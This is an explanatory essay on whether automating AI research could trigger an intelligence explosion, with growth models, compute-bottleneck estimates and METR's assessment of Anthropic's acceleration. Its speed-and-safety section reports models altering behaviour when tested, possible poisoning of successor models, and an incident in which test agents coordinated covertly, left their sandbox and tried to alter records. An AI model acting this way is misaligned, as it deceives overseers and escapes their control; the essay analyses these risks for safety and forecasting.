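The future Anthropic considers most likely falls short of the explosion Good described. In it, people remain part of the process and limit its speed, as Narayanan also expects. They differ mainly on how much acceleration is possible within that limit. Even in the third future, Anthropic, like Narayanan, expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory to set the pace of change for most people.

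### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had argued for a year and a half that models learn too poorly on the job to replace most workers. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

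Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 the models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that AI is starting to automate proof but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability, and he thinks AI research depends on these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, and they value many conjectures mainly for the theories that come out of attempts to prove them. An AI company wants a recipe that trains a better model for the same money, and it can use the recipe without knowing why it works.

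Patel also thinks that AI research contains many good combinations of ideas that nobody has tried. Models have succeeded in mathematics partly because they are persistent and can connect fields that no single person knows well. His example from AI is the transformer, the design behind current language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that researchers could have invented it two years earlier, since many already understood that attention, its central mechanism, was useful. If the whole field took two years to find such a valuable combination, it has probably missed others.

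The comparison is weakest where research needs taste, the ability to tell which problems matter and which results to trust. Anthropic replies that great ideas come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It adds that AI may lack taste for a time and then acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes. Its own tests suggest that Claude is partway there. Its best model usually made better suggestions than researchers who were about to take a wrong turn, but models usually did worse than researchers who were about to make a good move. If AI doesn't acquire taste, it could exhaust a great idea in months instead of years and then have to wait for a person to think of the next one.

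The need for experiments is a more serious difference. A computer can check a proof with certainty and little computation, but a company has to train a model to find out whether a training method works, and small-scale results may be misleading. Patel's example of the transformer illustrates the problem. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when it is low, so an AI that tested thousands of designs on tiny models might have underrated it.

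They reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and could learn to do it better. Algorithms that need less compute do not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for large training runs in the same proportion. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible. The fast-feedback view therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow this way, which Chan and colleagues say is unclear.

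Another objection, which Cindy Wu raised on X, is that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague aims into measures that a model can improve on without cheating. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist. They include how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open problems in mathematics it can solve, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He argues that real advances show up on many such measures at once, because learning methods are general. For example, researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, and it turned out to be good at generating images as well.

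Patel also commissioned a study of the data that companies would need. Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. The data had improved mostly because researchers learned to filter it and to generate artificial examples. Patel infers that an automated AI researcher could do this work without being an expert in any other field. The study supports him on basic training but is less relevant to skills such as medicine or management, where someone has to judge whether an answer is good and may not know for months.

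Patel's measures also capture some goals much better than others. A company can measure to several decimal places how well a model predicts text, but has no comparable measure of whether a model is honest when nobody is watching. If AI speeds up the parts of research where answers are easy to check, capability will tend to advance faster than alignment. Patel could therefore be right about the pace of research, but its dependence on easily checked answers would make that pace bad for safety.

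### Why speed itself is dangerous

Suppose testers need three months to find a serious fault in a new model. At the present pace, the company has made three months' progress by the time they report. At ten times that pace, it has made as much progress as it would now make in two and a half years, and it may have used the faulty model to help build several successors, giving the fault time to spread.

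Chan and colleagues fear that automation will also take people away from the work in which they find mistakes, and that people will lose the expertise to recognise them. Companies could have AI systems check one another, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A model whose aims differ from its developers' might "poison" its successors by shaping them to share its own aims. Anthropic describes a less deliberate version, in which the rare faults of today's models become more common and less well understood with each generation. It thinks people might lack the tools to tell whether this was happening.

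Tests before release offer less protection than they seem to, because models can notice when they are being tested. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a lecture in Toronto in November that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Oversight also failed in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had given cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident is direct evidence that agents can escape their limits and try to hide it, but not that a model would sabotage its successor, which nobody has reported.

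In remarks quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano says the main short-term danger is that automation will rapidly raise the quality and quantity of labour in AI research. In the interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and puts the risk that AI takes control from humanity in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. These estimates are one experienced researcher's judgement and are not derived from a model of the feedback loop. Even people who take the loop seriously disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

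Christiano's most distinctive argument is that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A company that saw its systems becoming dangerous might want to stop, but its security is too weak to keep thieves from taking the model or the methods behind it. It would then have to choose between continuing with a system it could not control and watching somebody else do so. He also doubts that companies could recognise when to stop, because their ways of assessing risk are too immature.

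Even a company that kept control of its AI could create trouble for everyone else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In Forethought's short version of the paper, they estimated that the cognitive labour AI provides was growing more than twentyfold a year. Governments facing such rapid progress would have to make a quick series of decisions that are hard to reverse, about new weapons, small groups that use AI to seize power, and whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people cannot leave all of these decisions to a future superintelligence, because some will come up before it exists.

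Chan and colleagues argue that defence may fall behind. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. The slow institutions that Narayanan relies on to limit AI's effects would delay the vaccine without slowing the virus. A country might also turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who know this might attack first.

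They concede that events could be gentler. AI may surpass people in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would give society time to adjust, and it may also speed up safety research. Christiano's hope rests largely on faster safety research. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, but that AI systems may find a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would still have to decide whether to trust that solution when AI progress was fastest and they understood the research least.

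## When automated research accelerates and when it stalls

Each software improvement gives an automated laboratory more researchers, but it also leaves harder problems to solve. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty, and slows if it doesn't. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research effort turns into new technology when ideas get harder to find. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that several recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt this equation.

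Let S stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company's software gets from a given chip. Let E stand for research effort, the amount of research going on at one time. Then

*growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)*

Here k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, the company needs four times as many researchers to double the speed, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the team stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time S doubles.

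The ratio λ/β, called r, measures the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers. Substituting S for E makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Each improvement therefore makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, while growth slows if r is below 1.

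### Above one and below it

Take λ = 1, and suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a year. At r = 2, β is 0.5, so the growth rate is proportional to the square root of S, and each doubling of S multiplies it by about 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes about 29% less time than the last. At r = 0.7, β is about 1.43, and each doubling takes about 35% more time. Ten doublings make software roughly a thousand times as efficient, and the time they take depends heavily on r:

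| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |

Duplicated work makes an explosion gentler even when r stays the same. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes only 16% less time than the last. Nathan Lambert expects a lot of duplication, arguing in *Lossy self-improvement* that a company gets more loss and repetition as it puts more computing power and agents on a problem. He expects that in hindsight, progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential.

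Progress could speed up suddenly even with r below 1, because automation may also raise research effort in one jump. Suppose efficiency has been doubling once a year, r is 0.7, λ is 1, and automation multiplies research effort by ten. The next doubling takes 1.2 months, the one after that takes 1.6, and the first four together take about eight months. That is four years of progress at the old rate, which would fit the definition of an intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues gave in September. The burst then fades, and by the ninth doubling progress is slower than it was before automation. Duplicated work would also weaken the burst, because at λ = 0.5, ten times the effort makes progress only about three times as fast.

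At r = 2, the doublings in the equation shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since some limit would intervene first, but he also thinks the equation makes it look too easy. In the equation, every small gain speeds up research immediately, whereas a company has to finish a better model before that model can help with the next.

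Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. It does if each trip takes half as long as the one before, but not if the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, because the total time then grows without limit. In practice, some step, such as a large training run, will probably set a minimum generation time.

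A minimum time for each trip around the loop limits growth less than it seems to. Suppose each trip takes three months and adds the square of the current capability, starting from 2. Capability then goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million within a year. Ord considers this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never infinite, the normal result when an accelerating loop's generation time can't fall below a minimum. The size of the gain from each trip matters as much as the number of trips. In an early example from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Halving it would take 69 such gains in a row.

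The equation also concerns efficiency, which is only part of what people fear. Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, has published several such models. One of them, by Davidson and co-authors, starts with AI that does research as well as a person and tracks how efficiently it runs, which avoids putting a number on intelligence. Ord points out that the result is a labour explosion, with ever more researchers of the same quality. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because the company could also use those researchers to make the model more intelligent.

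### When some of the work stays human

All of these cases assume that AI does the whole of the research. If people still have to do a share h of it, and AI does the rest a times as fast, then

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/a)*

If people still do a tenth of the work, AI that is ten times as fast makes the whole process 5.3 times as fast. AI that is a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast, close to the limit of ten that Narayanan's human bottleneck would impose.

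The limit of ten assumes that the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, so that more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Often it can, at least partly. For instance, a team with unlimited programming may need less judgement about which idea to try, because it can try them all. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the proportions are fixed. In a standard model with equally important tasks, an elasticity of 0.5 raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold, provided the company moves all its people to the tasks that AI cannot do.

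The share of tasks that only people can do may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: it lets a given amount of computing power do more research, and it reduces this human-only share. A 1% advance in technology reduces the share by μ%, where μ (mu) is the exponent for the second effect. If μ is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the share, so a tenfold limit rises to twentyfold after one doubling and fortyfold after two.

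This changes the condition for an explosion. When the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace, research effort can grow only as fast as the human share of tasks shrinks. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, growth then speeds up only if r × μ is above 1. At a company with r = 2 and μ = 0.4, progress would fade, although the same r would produce an explosion under full automation. The dispute over research taste is partly a dispute about μ. Narayanan's interstitial tasks would eventually make μ small, while Patel's forecast implies a large μ.

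AI will probably take over some research tasks sooner than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares the parts of AI development by how cheaply an agent can find out whether a change works. Agents may do well at improving prompts and the software that connects a model to its tools, because they can test many changes cheaply. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, is harder because finding out whether a change will work at full scale is expensive. The comparison is rough, but it gives a reason to expect quick early gains from automation and slower ones later, as the remaining problems need either human thought or large experiments.

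### Plenty of researchers, too few chips

Experiments need chips, and a company cannot copy chips as it copies a model. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, usually written σ (sigma). Let K be experiment compute and L research labour, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight. A common formula for the research effort they produce together is

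*E = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

At σ = 0.5 and K = 1, this reduces to 2L/(1 + L). Ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the research effort, a hundred times the labour gives just under 2 times, and the limit is 2 times however much labour is added. At σ = 0.8 the limit is 16 times. If σ is 1 or more there is no limit, although extra labour still adds less than it would if chips grew with it.

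| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

The millions of automated researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine could therefore double research effort or increase it far more, depending on σ. A ceiling on research effort limits the initial jump and also slows later growth, whatever the value of r, because ideas keep getting harder to find after effort stops rising.

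In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out when an explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, r must be higher (above 2 with equal weights). If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

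They also made a first attempt to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips will use many more chips per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will barely change its ratio. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which the ratio of chips to researchers rises when the relative price of labour rises by 1%. They estimated it for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

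The first estimate is 2.58, which means labour can replace computing power very easily. The second is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means labour cannot replace computing power at all. Both estimates cover the same companies and years and differ only in what they count as the input alongside labour. The first uses computing power itself, which became much cheaper relative to labour, and companies responded by using far more of it. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, but companies did not cut back on experiments in favour of staff.

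Better algorithms don't relieve a shortage of these large experiments, as Chan and colleagues noted, but better extrapolation from small ones would. If a company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest model, it can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant advantage of this kind does not affect whether an explosion occurs. An AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would therefore weaken the bottleneck in a way their model leaves out.

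The data are too thin to choose between the two versions. The staff numbers, from the business database PitchBook, do not separate researchers from salespeople. Some of the wages came from company accounts and others from job advertisements and salary websites. The figures for research compute are the weakest. News reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, so the second estimate does not reflect how many were actually run. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong".

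The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power in another way. They call the second result qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1 in their own theory, though too imprecise to distinguish from 1. This may matter less in practice than the threshold suggests. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 caps research effort at around 300 times the starting level, so research could still accelerate greatly before a shortage of chips stopped it.

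Computing power can also run short in other parts of the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the chips that run experiments from those that run the automated researchers and those that train the next model, and treats data as another input. If any of these runs short, a more capable model contributes less to the next improvement in algorithms. For example, running more automated researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments.

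The supply of chips will keep growing. If r is 0.7 and computing power doubles every year, software progress from automated research settles at about 2.3 doublings a year instead of fading, as long as no other bottleneck appears. AI could also speed up the growth in chip supply, first by designing better chips for existing factories, then by improving how factories make them, and eventually by running the robots and plants that build more factories. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple model in which AI does the work of doubling the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, speed in the model becomes infinite after four years. Ord notes that in reality each past doubling has needed more labour and capital than the one before. Using AI to expand the chip supply could still raise the limit that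 a fixed supply puts on progress, but manufacturing would make this feedback loop slower than one involving only software.

### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers estimate r from past data by comparing how fast software efficiency and research input have grown. If both have grown at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. Efficiency is easier to measure, because researchers can check how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old result. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it. A 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then of the research group Epoch AI, had a similar result.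 Whitfill and Wu summarise it as showing that r could be above 1, but that the evidence is imperfect and varies by field.

A modest error in estimating research input can change whether automated research is predicted to accelerate or stall. Suppose efficiency has tripled every year. If research input doubled every year, r is about 1.6, and full automation on fixed chips would set off an explosion. If research input quadrupled every year, r is about 0.8, and progress would slow instead. It is hard to tell which is closer to the truth because research input has no obvious unit. Staff numbers leave out experiments and staff quality. Spending mixes research with product work and leaves out the published academic methods that companies use for free.

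Past estimates of r also come from periods when researchers and chips increased together, whereas in a software explosion only the labour would grow. If chips and labour are equally important and σ is 1, only half of the measured r applies, so an estimate of 1.6 becomes 0.8. Applying a past estimate to automated research on fixed chips therefore requires an assumption about σ, which is at least as uncertain as r.

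Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, goes beyond the threshold and tries to calculate the size of the explosion. This requires more inputs, several of which have never been measured. One reader objected in a comment on the paper that half the inputs to one central estimate, of how steeply progress would accelerate, were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader also found no justification for the figure on how much parallel researchers get in one another's way, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a confident forecast that there will be no explosion. Guesses from people who do the work are worth something, and a model at least lets readers see which guess the result depends on.

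The best-known sceptical calculation of 2026 comes from Ramez Naam, a technology writer who predicted the rapid fall in the cost of solar power. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. He points to sharply diminishing returns behind impressive figures, and to the exponentially growing resources that companies need to keep up the present pace. He suggests that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects AI to advance incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and admits that he could be underestimating it, as many others have.

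Exponentially growing resources are weaker evidence against an explosion than they seem. Whenever β is above zero, steady progress requires exponentially growing research effort, whether r is 2 or 0.7. At r = 2, a company that doubles its efficiency every year has to double its research effort every two years, yet it would have an explosion if it automated all its research and could get around the shortage of chips. The relevant comparison is between the growth of the resources and the growth of what they produce. Naam's figure of five to ten is a claim about that comparison, so it is the part of the argument that should worry supporters of the fast-feedback view.

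The figure uses data from a period when people still did much of the research. The loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of its steps. A fivefold shortfall now is therefore good evidence that an explosion has not already begun, but weaker evidence about a fully automated laboratory. But the last steps may be the hardest to automate, in which case Naam's argument would hold for longer than the growing share of AI-written code suggests.

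Evidence from the wider economy is also hard to apply. Economists have often attributed the slowdown in productivity growth over the past fifty years to a shortage of good ideas, and work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors in 2020 strongly supported that explanation. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* challenges it and suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, the national figures overstate β, because they combine the difficulty of inventing something with the difficulty of bringing it to market. An AI company that uses its own inventions avoids much of the second difficulty. But both sides in the AI dispute already accept that β is above zero, and a trend across a whole economy cannot show whether it is above or below λ in one industry.

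### Why more of the same data will not settle it

Nobody has yet seen research labour rise a thousandfold without a matching increase in chips. In the past, AI companies added staff and chips at the same time, while their models kept growing. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate far beyond the record to predict what would happen. They also have to assume that σ stays constant, which simplifies the mathematics but may not hold. The first extra researchers might eliminate many wasteful experiments through better planning, and the next million might find no further improvements to make that way.

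Even signs of acceleration are hard to interpret. Chess computers have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, which is used to rate players. But the scale is logarithmic, so, as Ord notes, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and a general measure of AI capability has the same problem, since the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Most models use efficiency because it has a natural unit, computing power, but a change in capability would matter most to the world.

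Companies hold some of the missing facts. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies record how they divide computing power between uses, how researchers spend their time, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than to people. Records of how computing power is divided would replace the assumption that most weakens Whitfill and Wu's estimates. Records of spending bear directly on σ, because if the share that goes to people falls as their pay rises relative to the price of chips, chips are replacing them easily. Better records would still cover only the range of conditions in which companies have worked.

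Randomised trials could go further, and Whitfill and Wu hope to use them to estimate σ. A company might give comparable teams the same problem, randomly assign some of them more staff or more computing power, and compare how far they get. It could vary the size of a human team only a little, but it can run ten AI agents on one copy of the problem and ten thousand on another. By giving both groups the same chips for experiments, it could see whether the larger group finds better methods or mostly repeats the smaller group's work.

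## What has been measured inside the AI companies

The most direct evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from outsiders who read one company's internal records. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined whether capabilities inside the company were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

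Over eleven weeks, METR's team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not ask to try them. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

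Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### The index behind the number

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains in an analysis of an earlier Claude model, so it can keep rising after models have reached the top of any single test. Each model gets a number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, D, and another, a, for how sharply scores rise as models improve. A statistical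 program then looks for the numbers that best fit the results:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

With a = 1, a model two points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, a model four points above it 98%, and a model six points above it 99.8%. The last two scores are so close that a harder benchmark is needed to distinguish those models reliably. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the newest models get almost everything right.

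Even a single model's score is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic calculates its version of the index from internal as well as public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

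| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (old pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 |

At 1.9, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two. The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 largely to different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tests are only slightly harder than the rest, passing them represents less progress. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the index alone cannot rule out an acceleration of only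 10%.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading. Only the first explanation would weaken METR's conclusion.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

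METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Besides AI, the remaining possible causes include new methods that people found and more or better staff. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution and that METR said it had no decisive evidence.

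METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI is adding 0.8 of the old pace, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI is adding about a quarter of the old pace. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

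An acceleration of this size has happened before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have had a similarly good idea in 2025. Because of the earlier acceleration, METR is also comparing the past year with a period when the field as a whole was already moving quickly. But Anthropic may have been slower than the field then, which METR lists as one reason its estimate could be too high.

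*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. This finding is relevant to the dispute over scarce chips, but METR could not publish the details. METR also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" there. The acceleration so far therefore comes mainly from AI helping people do research.

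### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where this mattered, and it listed intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Several of these would help outsiders estimate the returns to research and how well labour replaces computing power. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

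Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since every rival would value a description of how to speed up AI research. But withholding this information also means that the public will have the least evidence about the areas where AI research is accelerating most.

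METR disclosed other problems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said in August that AI had greatly sped up research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate slightly under a factor of two, but thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and judged that the public report understated what was happening. METR's *Review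 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on when a more capable model requires stronger safeguards. It is met if overall progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks it already has. The answer depends partly on the baseline. If Anthropic's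 progress was unusually slow from March 2024 to October 2025, it could double that pace without doubling its fastest earlier one.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Researchers supply only part of what progress requires, so if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more.

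The calculation starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, and total growth then doubled from two units to four while training compute still contributed one, algorithms would have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress would be three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, their progress would be 2.5 times as fast. This step assumes that scores on the index track effective compute and that training compute kept growing at its old rate. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra widens the range to between two and three.

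Algorithmic progress in turn needs labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under these assumptions, the required increase in labour is the square of the desired acceleration, so making algorithmic progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring grew fast enough to offset this at the old pace, but at the new pace AI has to supply the extra labour. The uplift needed therefore rises after months of rapid progress, and Cotra puts the later figure at perhaps ten. This assumes that ideas get harder to find and that the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. The researcher who credited hiring with most of the speed-up would presumably question the second assumption.

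Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days in every calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

The answer depends heavily on the starting point and the assumed elasticity. If the pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 instead of two, the same first two steps give an uplift of only 2.6 to 3.2. At Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity estimate of 2.58, Cotra's range of four to nine becomes about three to six, and at 0.8 it becomes about five to fourteen. At 0.5, if labour and experiment compute are equally important and compute stays fixed, no amount of labour could more than double algorithmic progress. So if METR is right about the pace and about AI's share of it, the most pessimistic views of the chip bottleneck are hard to defend, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers far more computing power for experiments.

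Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain but says it fits what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### Asking people and timing them

METR has its own reason to distrust such reports. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is poor evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, because the models were far weaker and, as Kwa (2026) notes, some of the developers had little experience with AI. But the developers' misjudgment is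 still a reason to doubt any survey that asks people how much AI speeds them up.

When METR tried to measure the effect again with newer tools, too many developers were unwilling to work without AI. A randomised trial needs people who will work either with or without it. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks for which they most want it, the measured benefit will be too small. Their refusal is some evidence that AI had become useful to them, although developers in the 2025 trial also liked using AI when it slowed them down.

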